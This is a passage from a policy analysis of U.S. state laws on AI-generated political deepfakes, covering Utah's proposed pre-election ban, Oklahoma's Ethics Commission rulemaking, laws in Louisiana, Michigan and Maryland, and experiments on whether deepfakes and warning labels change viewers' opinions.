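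Legislators then assigned the subject for official study between sessions. The study listed in the Utah Legislature's *Approved Interim Study Items 2026* (2026) was still about labels. It covered when and how campaigns should have to disclose AI in audio, visual and printed ads, and whether the law should address AI that enhances, alters or misleads.

The Government Operations Interim Committee, a committee of both houses chaired by Sen. Ronald Winterton and Rep. Calvin Roberts, took up the study on August 19. The Utah Legislature's *Agenda Government Operations Interim Committee* (2026) lists a review of Utah's law, other states' rules and related court cases, but names no witnesses for that item. Adam Kuckuk of the National Conference of State Legislatures had briefed the committee on election deepfakes in June 2025.

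The ban was Balderree's idea, although Rep. Doug Fiefia, who is better known for his work on AI, also featured in coverage of the debate. Balderree (2026), in *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, outlines the plan on a single page with the same date as the meeting. It defines a "prohibited political deepfake" as media that meets four conditions:

- AI produced it.
- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it is real.
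- A person it depicts did not consent to it.
- Its maker intended to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.

It would be a class B misdemeanor to distribute such media, knowingly or with reckless disregard, in the 45 days before a nominating convention, primary, general election or special election. The penalty is up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. Balderree explains that other campaign violations, such as illegal spending and reporting failures, are also class B misdemeanors.

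Two days later Balderree discussed the plan on a local radio show. The show's description, KSL's *State lawmakers look to ban AI-deepfake political ads close to Election Day* (2026), describes the plan as a step beyond the 2024 disclosure rules, in light of problems in other states during the midterms. In interviews with Rikard-Bell, Fiefia focused on definitions and free speech, and Amacher of Utah Valley University opposed an outright ban. Researchers at that university had found no statistically significant difference between how a deepfake and a real video affected opinions.

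### What the ban would change

A label would no longer be enough in the last 45 days. That would move Utah closer to Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, the only three states that banned certain deepfakes even with a warning as of June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). A Utah campaign that released a clip like the Ossoff one in October would face a misdemeanor charge, unless a court decided that the absurd script made it clear the clip was a joke. Hilton's robot would remain legal with a label.

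The outline's title and definition aren't limited to paid ads, even though its stated objective mentions "political advertisements". If the final bill followed the definition, it would cover the fake Cox video and anyone who reposted it knowing it was fake. Prosecutors could also investigate an anonymous account, which a private plaintiff would struggle to do. But they would probably bring charges after the election, and the outline doesn't provide for an injunction to take down a video before people vote.

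For a candidate who goes through a convention, a primary and a general election, the ban would apply for three 45-day periods, or 135 days in all if they don't overlap. For the 2026 general election, the period would have started on September 19, compared with October 4 under AB 502.

The definition has two gaps that a full draft could fix. First, it doesn't explicitly require that the media show something false. Suppose a campaign used AI to sharpen a blurry but genuine video of its opponent insulting voters. The video would look real, the opponent wouldn't have consented, and the campaign would want to influence the election. Posting it could then be a crime, depending on whether AI had "produced" the video.

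Second, the definition seems to cover only content that depicts a person without their consent. A fake video of ballots burning in an empty room could do a lot of damage on election night, but it would probably fall outside the definition because it shows nobody. AB 502 covers fakes of election equipment separately.

The plan is also vulnerable under the First Amendment. It has no explicit exemption for satire, so close imitations like the Kamala Harris parody would be at risk. It requires an intent to influence an election, but almost everyone who makes a political video has that intent, so the requirement does little to narrow the plan. The Texas law also requires an intent to deceive. Judge Mendez's ruling against California's AB 2839 doesn't bind courts in Utah. However, his objection that the state hadn't tried less restrictive alternatives would be awkward for Utah's legislature, which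 already has a labeling law and has done little to strengthen it. Criminal penalties would probably make a court even more skeptical.

### Why it had to wait until 2027

Interim committees can study a problem and prepare bills, but they can't pass laws. Utah's regular session runs from January to early March, so the next one after the August meeting was in 2027. Bills normally take effect 60 days after the session ends, according to the Utah Governor's Office. Only a special session could have changed the rules in time for the midterms.

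No bill based on Balderree's outline appears to have been public by early December. A bill passed in 2027 on the usual schedule would take effect around May, in time for that fall's city elections if the final text covers them.

Fiefia will be in the state Senate by then, having unseated an incumbent, Broadband Breakfast reports. Republican lawmakers in Utah can face pressure over AI bills from a Republican White House. White House officials spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop an earlier bill on transparency by AI developers, without offering changes that would make it acceptable, according to a source in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the deepfake plan might face similar pressure, because it would regulate people who distribute fakes rather than AI companies.

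### The case for technology-neutral rules

On Election Day, Utah County commissioner Amelia Powers Gardner and technology policy writer Bartlett Cleland criticized laws aimed at AI in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (2026). They argued that legislators should punish specific kinds of deception, whatever tools people use. Powers Gardner, whose term as commissioner runs to the end of 2026, was the county's elected clerk and auditor from 2019 to 2021.

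Their practical argument is that a liar can get around a narrow legal definition of AI by producing the same lie with another tool, while a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. They propose that using AI should not make lawful conduct unlawful, or unlawful conduct lawful.

The proposed rules would target false information about voting times, places and procedures, made-up endorsements, hidden funding for political messages, and the impersonation of candidates and election officials. To violate them, a speaker would have to know a statement was false and intend to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The rules would apply shortly before an election and mainly to campaigns, committees and paid consultants, and they would protect parody and news. A label would be preferred to a ban where it would solve the problem, but the same label rules should apply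 to human-made and AI-generated ads.

Utah's current law violates their principle, because it requires a label on an ad with a cloned voice but not on one with a hired impressionist. Balderree's plan also violates it. As the sharpened video shows, "produced by artificial intelligence" could cover ordinary editing if read broadly. On a narrow reading, a campaign could avoid the ban by making its fake in conventional editing software.

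The court rulings are a less convincing argument against AI-specific laws. Powers Gardner and Cleland cite the ruling against AB 2839, but they acknowledge that the law was "less a technology ban than a deception ban". It failed because it restricted too much speech, not because it singled out AI. Their own categories would also need careful drafting. "Impersonation", for example, raises the same question as the federal ban about whether faking an opponent's words is enough to count.

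Matthew Birong, a Vermont legislator who supports AI-specific rules, told Seven Days that his state's bill mostly avoids restricting speech by requiring people to disclose the method they used. This is a reasonable defense of labels, but not of a ban like Balderree's. A label also doesn't have to mention AI. New York's label reads that the media "has been manipulated", which is true of any fake, however it was made.

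A rule can also target both a technology and a specific deception. A federal bill from Sens. Alex Padilla and Jeff Merkley would ban false AI-generated content intended to suppress votes, such as wrong polling times. In *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*, Padilla's office justifies the focus on AI by pointing to how rapidly its use is spreading.

The best reply is probably that a law limited to AI restricts less speech. Voters are used to impressionists and actors in attack ads, and a ban on impersonation by any method could threaten both. Convincing fake video used to take skill and money, but now almost anyone can make it with AI, so a legislature has some reason to start with AI. A court might still ask why an equally convincing fake made without AI should be legal. California's definition of materially deceptive content, which covers any digital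 method, is a decent compromise. It leaves live actors alone, and nobody has to decide whether a particular editing tool counts as AI. Utah could adopt that definition and limit it to content that shows something that didn't happen, which would fix the problem with the sharpened video.

The New Hampshire robocalls in Joe Biden's cloned voice give each side some support. Prosecutors charged the consultant behind them under ordinary laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and federal regulators fined him $6 million under existing rules on faked caller ID. But a jury acquitted him of every state charge in June 2025, so supporters of new laws can fairly say that the old ones didn't produce a conviction. The defense, however, had argued that the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate on the ballot, neither of which concerns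 AI. A defendant could try the same arguments against Balderree's ban, which also depends on what counts as a "candidate" and an "election".

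## How do the other states regulate AI in campaigns, and what did Oklahoma consider?

Most states that regulate AI in campaigns require labels. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state lawmakers, counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Twenty-eight required a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned some deepfakes even if labeled. Oklahoma had no law of either kind. Its Ethics Commission worked on a labeling rule in the second half of the year but apparently had not adopted it by early December.

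### Why the counts differ

The 31 states include two where federal judges have struck down a law. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) gives the NCSL figures as 29 states with laws in effect, plus California and Hawaii. This slightly understates California's regulation, because Judge Mendez's rulings left its 2019 deepfake law and its labeling rule for political committees in force. Those two laws are presumably why NCSL lists California among the labeling states. A count made after September, when AB 502 took effect, might list California as a fourth state with a ban.

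Other trackers have also had trouble classifying California. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), which lists 17 of the first 20 states to regulate these deepfakes as requiring labels and three, including California, as having bans. Elsewhere, the institute put 18 of the same 20 states in the labeling group.

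Some differences are probably mistakes. The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *Special Commission Meeting* (2026), a set of slides from June, gives the total as 36 states, but the categories on the same slide add up to 30. Local reporters repeated the figure of 36. The commission's August slides give 31.

According to MultiState's *Deepfakes in Electoral Campaigns*, California and Texas passed the first of these laws in 2019, and few states followed until Michigan, Minnesota and Washington did in 2023. Six states had such laws by January 2024, according to the Oklahoma slides. That year, state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on AI and political messaging and enacted 14 (NCSL, 2024). Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* reports that the number of states with such laws rose from 21 to 28 between January and July 2025.

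If Ballotpedia and NCSL count in roughly the same way, only three more states began regulating AI in campaigns in the following year. The ruling against AB 2839 and President Trump's order against state AI laws both came in that period and may have discouraged some legislatures. There were also fewer states left without such rules.

These laws have passed in states run by Republicans, including Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Tennessee, and in states run by Democrats, including Maryland, Oregon, New York and Washington. Public Citizen's *Tracker* found bipartisan support in every state where a law had passed. In 2025, bills won over 90 percent of the vote in the Kentucky House and the South Dakota Senate. Apart from one Democrat, only Republicans voted against the bills that the R Street Institute followed that year. Those votes came before the 2026 campaign, in which Republicans paid for most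 of the AI ads, so a new bill might get less Republican support now.

### The choices in every law

A memo for the Montana Legislature summarizes several laws from 2024 that differ on whether they regulate AI or deception. Oregon requires a disclaimer on campaign ads that use synthetic media. Indiana requires one only if the media shows something materially inaccurate, a reasonable person couldn't tell that it was altered, and the person shown did not consent. Steve Hilton's ad about a robotic party machine would therefore need no label in Indiana. Washington's law covers any manipulated audio or video in certain election ads, including fakes made without AI.

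The laws also protect different people. Tennessee's rule covers deepfakes that impersonate candidates. Maryland's covers false depictions of any person, which should include a county clerk or a poll worker. Louisiana's protects candidates for state and local office but not candidates for Congress or president. Louisiana may have excluded them to avoid a fight over whether federal campaign law overrides state disclaimer requirements, but as a result, a fabricated video about a U.S. Senate race needs no AI warning there.

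Many laws apply only if the person responsible had a particular state of mind. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, Minnesota bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates, labeled or not, when someone circulates them to injure the candidate or influence the election. As with Balderree's plan in Utah, almost any campaign would meet the condition of intending to influence the election.

In more than half of the 28 states on Ballotpedia's list, the law covered only material distributed within a set number of days before an election. Texas has one of the shortest periods, at 30 days, while Maryland's ban applies all year. A short period is easier to defend in court but doesn't cover a fake that spreads over the summer.

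Penalties vary even among states that only require a label. Oregon and Indiana impose civil penalties. New Mexico makes it a crime to distribute materially deceptive media without the disclaimer, or to agree to do so. Louisiana has both civil and criminal penalties, and which applies depends on whether the fake is an ad or a phone call.

States also differ on who enforces the law. Utah lets any person sue. In Louisiana, local district attorneys generally decide whether to prosecute over an unlabeled ad.

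Many states exempt parody, satire and news outlets that show a deepfake to report on it. Utah, unlike New York, doesn't exempt satire. States often treat online platforms separately. In Maryland, for example, election officials can seek a court order to remove false voting information, but not against a service that only hosts other people's posts.

| State | Is a labeled deepfake legal? | What the law covers | Notable conditions and penalties |
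|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Yes | Ads that falsely depict state or local candidates; campaign calls with an AI copy of a public figure's voice | Up to two years in prison for some unlabeled ads; civil fines for calls |
| Maryland | No, at any time of year | Realistic fakes of a person, made with AI or other digital tools | Requires harm, or intended harm, to a voter or ballot petition; up to five years in prison |
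| Michigan | Yes | Political ads and prerecorded calls made with AI, among other media | The notice can state that the events shown did not happen |
| Minnesota | Not during the regulated period | Unauthorized deepfakes of candidates | Requires intent to injure a candidate or influence the election; criminal penalties |
| New Mexico | Yes | Materially deceptive media | Criminal penalties for leaving out the disclaimer |
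| Texas | Not in the last 30 days | Deepfake videos | Requires intent to deceive, and to hurt a candidate or influence the result; up to a year in jail |

### Louisiana, Michigan and Maryland

Louisiana passed two laws in the spring of 2026. The June law requires a clear warning on messages for or against a candidate that use AI to show the candidate saying or doing something they never said or did. It applies to printed material, broadcasts and online ads. Someone who leaves out the warning and damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters can be fined up to $2,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both.

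The other law, from May, covers phone calls and fits the Biden robocall better than most deepfake laws do. A campaign call that uses an AI copy of a public figure's voice must begin with a disclosure. The state's ethics board can impose civil fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. According to the Kansas Press Association, Louisiana's warning on ads covers how the content was made, not whether its accusations are true.

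Michigan's notice can tell them more. In June, Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, posted an AI-generated ad in which he drives a tractor toward the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, who has fallen to the ground. At the end, an AI-generated copy of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, explains that Michigan law requires a disclosure and that the video "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur". The ad is described in Hermani (2026), *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*

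This wording is more useful to a viewer than Utah's "contains content generated by AI". But Nesbitt's campaign had a deepfake say the notice, making it another joke at a Democrat's expense. A legislature can prescribe a label's wording but may have little control over how viewers take it. Rep. Penelope Tsernoglou, who sponsored the law, told Hermani that AI was moving so fast that the state had to protect people from reckless uses as well as malicious ones.

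Maryland's ban took effect on June 1, 2026, and looks like the toughest law in the country. It applies year-round and covers fakes made without AI, and a conviction can bring a fine of up to $5,000 as well as prison. News stories have described it as a complete ban on deepfake political ads.

To violate the law, a person must knowingly or recklessly create, use or spread a deepfake to produce materially false information, and must intend something like influencing how people vote. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, without defining harm, so misleading voters about a candidate is not automatically a violation.

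Maryland's law could turn out to be narrower than Minnesota's, depending on how judges read "harm". If they read it to mean something like losing the chance to vote, the ban would mostly cover fakes about voting itself, which Mendez thought a state could punish. If they decide that a voter who believes a false confession has been harmed, the ban would cover most deceptive deepfakes of candidates and be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

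The rules for an ad like the fake video of Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator, depend on where it runs. Louisiana's law would not require an AI warning on a similar clip of a sitting senator, because the race is federal. In Michigan the clip would probably be legal if it carried the required notice. In Maryland a notice would not be a defense, but prosecutors would have to identify the harm to a voter.

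Maryland also requires its chief election official to publicly correct any credibly reported false claim about how to vote, who won or what rights voters have, according to the Kansas Press Association. The State Board of Elections also keeps a "rumor control" page. This approach is close to one of the alternatives to a ban that Mendez suggested. However, the correction requirement doesn't cover every lie about a candidate, and a correction may come after people have voted.

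### The ads in Oklahoma's race for governor

Most of the examples in Oklahoma's debate came from the state's Republican primary in June 2026. Make Oklahoma Great Again, a political action committee that does not reveal its donors, released several television ads with deepfakes of candidates for governor. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reports that the group spent $3.8 million in the second quarter on ads attacking one candidate, Mike Mazzei. In one ad, a fake Mazzei hugs Hillary Clinton while a narrator calls him a "Clinton lover, Trump hater".

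Another ad mocked Charles McCall, who had chopped a banana in half in a real commercial as a threat to anyone "pushing sex changes for kids". The group's ad put a banana in McCall's pocket, named him "Banana Chuck" and accused him of secretly supporting the operations. It combined parody with a serious accusation, and anyone applying a rule that exempts parody would have to separate the two.

The same group portrayed the attorney general, Gentner Drummond, as a heroic fighter pilot, which led to accusations that Drummond's campaign was behind the attacks. In May, Drummond sued Gov. Kevin Stitt, a political action committee and the Club for Growth, a national conservative group, alleging that they had worked together on ads against him. One ad called him "America's Wokest RINO" (Republican in name only), as if Trump had said it.

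Stitt, in his last year as governor, threatened in May to call a special session of the legislature over the Clinton ad, and said on CNN in early June that he was considering one. In late July, he and Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, called for limits on deceptive AI in campaigns at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Oklahoma City. Oklahoma lawmakers had still not acted by mid-August.

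### What had happened to earlier bills

Oklahoma legislators had been proposing rules for three years. In 2024 Reps. Arturo Alonso-Sandoval and Daniel Pae sponsored House Bill 3825, which did not become law. It would have banned "deceptive and fraudulent" deepfakes of candidates. According to BABL AI's *Oklahoma Proposes Bill to Ban Deceptive Political Deepfakes*, the bill's main test was whether realistic AI media deceived voters by showing speech or conduct that did not occur.

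In 2025 Oklahoma Rep. Carl Newton, a Republican, wrote a bill against deepfake images of candidates or parties within 90 days of an election. The bill never got a committee hearing, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Newton explained that "we hate to limit" AI because people want to benefit from it, though he thought there was some appetite for a law against using it to "hoodwink people". Trump signed his order on AI months after the 2025 session ended, so it can't explain why the bill got no hearing, but it may have influenced the next session.

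Newton's ban, which covered the 90 days before each election, would have applied without a break from about March until November 2026. Oklahoma holds a primary in June, and in 2026 it had a runoff on August 25 and the general election on November 3, so the three 90-day periods would have overlapped.

For the 2026 session, Sen. Ally Seifried instead proposed Senate Bill 746, a disclosure law that would have required candidates, parties and committees to label ads that use generative AI to show real people in made-up situations. It would also have let candidates sue to stop an ad or recover damages, as The Frontier reported. A broader bill by Rep. Neil Hays would have made it unlawful to create and distribute fakes of anyone without written consent if they were meant to cause emotional, financial, reputational or physical harm. That bill cleared a House committee unanimously in February (Oklahoma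 House of Representatives, *AI Deepfake Bill Clears Criminal Judiciary Committee Unanimously*, 2026).

Hays's bill could have covered the Clinton hug even though it wasn't about elections, because most attack ads are meant to damage a reputation. It is unclear what happened to the bill later. No bill on AI in campaign ads passed that session, according to Ponca City Now's *Oklahoma Ethics Commission adding guardrails on artificial intelligence in campaign ads*.

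### The Ethics Commission's rule

Oklahoma's Ethics Commission did most of the state's work on regulating AI in campaigns in August, although news coverage that month grouped the state's lawmakers with those of California and Utah. The legislature had finished its regular session and appears to have had no bill on the subject before it. The commission, created by the state constitution, writes rules for state campaigns and ballot measures. Legislators have the final say on those rules and can also pass their own statute without waiting for the commission.

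Lee Anne Bruce Boone, the commission's executive director, said the process began after officials, campaigns and members of the public complained about mailers concerning four officeholders. On June 5 the commission held a special meeting to start work on a rule. Its staff presented options ranging from no action to a label on all political messages that contain synthetic media. A narrower option would have covered only deceptive media meant to harm a candidate. An ad containing a fake made from existing footage would also have had to direct viewers to the unedited version.

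The choice between these options would affect which ads in the primary were covered. A rule for all synthetic media would require a label on both the fighter pilot and the Clinton hug. A rule that depends on harm and deception would not cover the pilot, and the banana ad would be a hard case. Mazzei's spokesman told Ponca City Now that the campaign did not use AI because "we just copy and paste graphics". Crude composites can also mislead people, but they might fall outside both rules, and would do so if the rules were limited to AI.

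The commissioners mostly favored doing something. Murphy and Bell (2026) reported in *Oklahoma ethics agency to consider regulating use of AI in political campaigns* that the chair, Justin Meek, wanted the draft to be "as stringent, limiting and prohibitive as possible". Another commissioner, Adam Weintraub, called the season's examples malicious and could see nothing positive coming from generative AI in campaigns. He liked the idea of labels and was curious about Maryland's approach. Howard Johnson, who was about to leave the commission, wanted rules on the size of the text, how long it stays on screen and how fast a narrator reads it.

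The staff were more cautious. In their slides, they warned of the constitutional objections that federal judges had raised in California and Hawaii. At the regular meeting on August 13, Bruce Boone explained that most states had chosen visible disclosures rather than bans to avoid court battles. She told the Tulsa Flyer that regulating content did not seem to be the commission's aim "at this point".

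Labels are the safer choice, but the staff's slides may overstate how safe they are. Mendez applied strict scrutiny to the labels in California's law as well as to its ban. A short notice from a committee that already has to name its sponsor would be much easier to defend than the label Johnson specified in detail, if that label ended up covering half the screen.

Politicians made most of that month's comments to reporters, not in formal testimony. Rep. Jim Olsen, the Republican who chairs the House Elections and Ethics Committee, said he would start with disclosure and "eventually have both" labels and a ban. He called the courts "the elephant in the room" but thought legislators should do their job and let judges do theirs. Drummond, who faced Mazzei in the August runoff, had promised in a debate to ban "the manipulation of AI". Mazzei said only that people should deal with AI "appropriately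 and respectfully".

Sen. Julia Kirt, who led the Senate's Democrats, said her caucus had generally supported stronger rules. She worried most that the state would adopt them without giving the commission the means to investigate. That worry seems reasonable, because someone would have to work out which ads used AI. According to the commission's slides, advertising on Oklahoma campaigns had reached $59.4 million by June 4, before the primary was over.

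### Where Oklahoma stood in December

The Oklahoma Ethics Commission moved closer to a disclosure rule for AI political messaging at its September 10 meeting, according to Ramos (2026) in *Oklahoma Ethics Commission inches toward disclosure rules around AI political messaging*. In November, it scheduled a public hearing for December 3 on proposed rule amendments for 2027, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Ethics Commission sets public hearing date for proposed rules changes* (2026).

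The commission met that day, but Ramos's *Oklahoma ethics commission considers new code of conduct for public officials* (2026) focuses on a separate proposal by Weintraub about officials' behavior. The only account of where the AI rule stood afterwards seems to be *Oklahoma Ethics Commission Weighs AI Disclosure Rules After Deepfake Attack Ads* (2026), an unsigned article on Focal News, a little-known site. According to the article, the rule would apply to candidates and their supporters, and the commission had not scheduled a final vote. The rule would cover Make Oklahoma Great Again, whose ads started the debate, only if "supporters" includes outside groups.

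The Oklahoma Ethics Commission has little time to act, because it sends the rules it has adopted to the governor and the legislature on the second day of the session, in February, according to its *Rules/Laws* page. A rule adopted after that would presumably have to wait until 2028, unless legislators passed their own law first. Bruce Boone warned in August that some commissioners might want a stricter rule than others and that "we may not get agreement".

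### Massachusetts

Bills in Massachusetts got much further than those in Oklahoma but still stalled. In February 2026 the state House passed two with near-unanimous support. One would ban maliciously deceptive campaign media within 90 days of an election, and the other would require labels on AI-generated political ads. The Senate had passed neither by late August. At that point, Curi and Deehan expected the state to have no deepfake law by Election Day.

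Massachusetts had enacted a deepfake rule before. According to a footnote on Ballotpedia's page, a law of November 20, 2024, both created the rule and repealed it as of February 1, 2025. No general election took place while it was in effect.

During the delay in 2026, a Republican running for governor used an AI copy of Gov. Maura Healey's voice in an Instagram ad. The labeling bill would presumably have required a notice on the ad, and the other bill might have banned it if it had run in the last 90 days before an election. Democrats have large majorities in both houses in Massachusetts, as Republicans do in Oklahoma, so divided government can't explain why the bills didn't pass in either state. Georgia's bills on AI videos also failed, after passing the House twice.

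## Do political deepfakes change votes, and do labels help?

In experiments, deepfakes can make people think worse of a politician, and a clear warning only partly reverses this effect. Whether deepfakes change votes is much less certain, because researchers have mostly measured what people say in a survey a few minutes after watching a video. Viewers often overlook small labels, and large ones make people trust an ad less, even if it contains no AI.

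### The Utah Valley University study

Five days before Utah's June 2026 primary, researchers at Utah Valley University released an experiment that later came up in the debate over Heidi Balderree's proposed ban. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a deepfake persuades people as well as a real video does. The 632 participants, recruited online, were a politically representative sample of the US population.

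The team filmed two of its researchers reciting the same script, then used AI to replace one's face and voice with the other's. This took a weekend on an old student laptop, according to TechBuzz News (2026). The scripts argued for or against a fictional ballot measure on federal housing assistance, which the team chose because it was unlikely to stir strong feelings.

Participants first said how they would vote, why, and how firmly they held that view. The team then showed each of them one of four videos at random (real or deepfake, for or against the measure) and asked the same questions again. Participants also rated the speaker's knowledge, trustworthiness and persuasiveness on seven-point scales. They learned that the video might be a deepfake only after answering these questions, and then guessed whether it was.

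Nielson (2026) reported in *‘You can’t tell’* that about 50 percent of people who saw a real video changed their opinion, compared with about 55 percent of those who saw a deepfake. The difference was not statistically significant. But with 632 people split roughly in half, only a gap of about eight points or more would have been significant, so the result doesn't rule out a modest advantage for deepfakes.

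Only 16.4 percent of participants who saw a deepfake identified it as one, while 58.7 percent thought it was real and the rest were unsure. TechBuzz News reported this as an 84 percent chance of believing a fake confession, which wrongly counts the unsure viewers as believers. Across all four videos, 19.3 percent of participants guessed "deepfake", so people who saw a real video were more likely to call it fake than people who saw a deepfake.

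Familiarity with deepfakes didn't help people classify the videos. Those who said they were "extremely familiar" with deepfakes classified 40.5 percent of the videos correctly, compared with 41.9 percent for those who said they were "not at all familiar". Confident viewers were no more accurate either. Among people who were very or extremely confident about a deepfake, 58 percent were wrong and 16 percent were right, almost the same as among everyone who saw a deepfake. These figures don't support the team's warning that the most confident viewers were the most likely to be wrong.

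The study's main weakness is that it lacked a control group that watched no video. Some people change their answer simply because they are asked the same question twice, so we can't tell how much of the change the videos caused. The team also ignored the direction of the change, so a viewer who was annoyed into voting the other way counted the same as one who was persuaded.

The deepfakes also didn't show a politician, and both versions made the same arguments. So the experiment suggests that an argument loses little persuasiveness when a synthetic spokesperson delivers it. That is relevant to ads with AI-generated narrators, but much less so to something like the Ossoff clip, which works only if viewers connect the words with a particular senator. People also probably change their minds more easily about a housing measure they have just read for the first time than about a politician they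 already like or dislike.

### Video compared with other false claims

AB 502 covers fake audio, images and video but not made-up quotations in plain text. That distinction makes most sense if deepfakes mislead people more than other lies do, but research by Christopher Lucas and colleagues found that they don't. Lucas gave expert evidence for the challengers in the California case. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes the study, which appeared in the Journal of Politics.

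However, a 2025 review, *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, covers two experiments in which participants found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text, with or without a photo. In two others, fake videos of politicians making disrespectful or out-of-character statements lowered viewers' opinions of those politicians.

The conflict may come partly from what researchers measure, because someone can doubt a video and still think less of the person in it. The psychology news site PsyPost describes an experiment by Hameleers and colleagues in the US and the Netherlands where this happened. Participants doubted the fake videos, and seeing more of them didn't make the claims more believable, but the politicians' reputations still suffered. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the footage but didn't repair the reputations. This supports Cailin O'Connor's argument that a fake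 can do harm without fooling anyone.

The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week. If that also happens in real campaigns, a fake released the weekend before an election is much more dangerous than one released in August. That would support applying the rules only for a short period before an election, such as the 30 days in Texas and in AB 502. However, participants in the experiment stopped seeing the fakes, while a campaign could keep airing one until election day.

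### From a survey answer to a vote

None of these experiments measured how people voted. A voter may think a little less of a candidate and still vote for them out of party loyalty, or may forget the video by election day. Scott Brennen, who led a study of AI labels at New York University, told Marketplace (2024) that ads in general rarely change whom people vote for.

It is hard to estimate how much of an effect measured in a survey would survive in a real campaign. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a video that moved opinion on an immigration proposal by 16 percentage points immediately after people watched it. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to guess how much of that effect would remain a day after someone saw the video as a YouTube ad. If a tenth remained, the effect would be 1.6 points. That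 could still decide a very close race, but only if most voters saw the ad and the other side had no effective reply.

Field experiments are more convincing because they test the effect of what people see in ordinary life. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45, recruited during the 2024 campaign. Researchers used quizzes with rewards to get some participants to follow progressive-minded video creators, and encouraged a comparison group to follow creators who almost never discussed politics. Following the progressive creators made people more politically engaged and moved their policy views to the left.

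So online video can change political attitudes when people keep watching it. But these creators were real people whom participants followed over time, which is different from seeing a single fake clip. A similar experiment with deepfakes would be hard to justify because it would deceive voters about real candidates.

Skeptics also point out that researchers choose what people watch in survey experiments, while people outside the lab mostly choose for themselves. A video that mocks Karen Bass will therefore tend to spread among people who already want to vote against her. On this view, much political AI content entertains a candidate's supporters without winning anyone over. Data on who sees deepfakes partly support the skeptics. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most fake images reached small audiences and came from accounts with little visibility. The most realistic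 ones were rare but drew more engagement than most other political fakes.

The skeptics' argument is stronger for fan videos than for paid ads. The group Make Oklahoma Great Again put its deepfakes on television, where undecided viewers would see them without seeking them out. Reaching people who already agree can also matter, because a video may persuade them to donate or vote, or give them what looks like proof that the other side cheated.

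### How much a warning helps

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments on whether people disregard a video after learning that it is fake. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that she had been seen eating meat.

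Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning at all. The researchers also filmed real versions with an actor and put the same warnings on them. The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty or maybe guilty and cited the video as a reason.

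| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bribe confession, first experiment | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Fake bribe confession, second experiment | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real bribe confession, second experiment | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Fake meat-eating confession | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Real meat-eating confession | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

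In a control group, background noise covered the incriminating words, and only 10 to 12 percent thought the video showed Carter was guilty. So the specific warning removed about half of the fake's effect in the second experiment. Even among those who said they thought the video was fake, around half relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

The fictional setting makes this striking result hard to interpret. Carter did not exist, and participants knew only what the researchers told them about him. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, whom viewers can call a murderer without believing that anyone died. The groups were also small, with as few as 34 people.

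*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness who named a local politician as the driver. Some received a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

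In both experiments, the warning made participants less sure that the politician was guilty, but they still thought his guilt more likely than people who had seen no video did. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. This reduced the deepfake's influence more than the warning did, although the witness had never said what the deepfake showed. Together, the warning and the information about the convictions cut the deepfake's influence by only about half.

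This study has the best design for judging warnings, because of its size and its control group. But the control group never heard any accusation against the politician, so the study can't show that video is especially powerful. A written accusation might have worked just as well.

The experiment may also overestimate how well warnings work in practice. Participants saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video, and no state's label gets that much attention. But the video showed an invented councilman, and the researchers think a warning could work better when a fake clearly contradicts what a well-known person has said before. If so, labels would protect a senator such as Jon Ossoff better than a candidate for a town council.

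Judge Mendez suggested labels and public education as alternatives to California's ban. The experiments give a state some reason to argue that labels don't achieve the same thing as a ban. Public education looks even less effective. The general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment didn't make people any more likely to recognize the deepfake, but it made them trust the real confession less. In Hameleers's experiment, media literacy warnings had almost no effect.

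### The labels that laws require

The warnings in these experiments described a video as a deepfake or as probably false. Most legal labels are vaguer. Utah's uses the phrase "generated by AI", and New York's uses the word "manipulated". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that people correctly connect "AI generated" with content made by AI, but take "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

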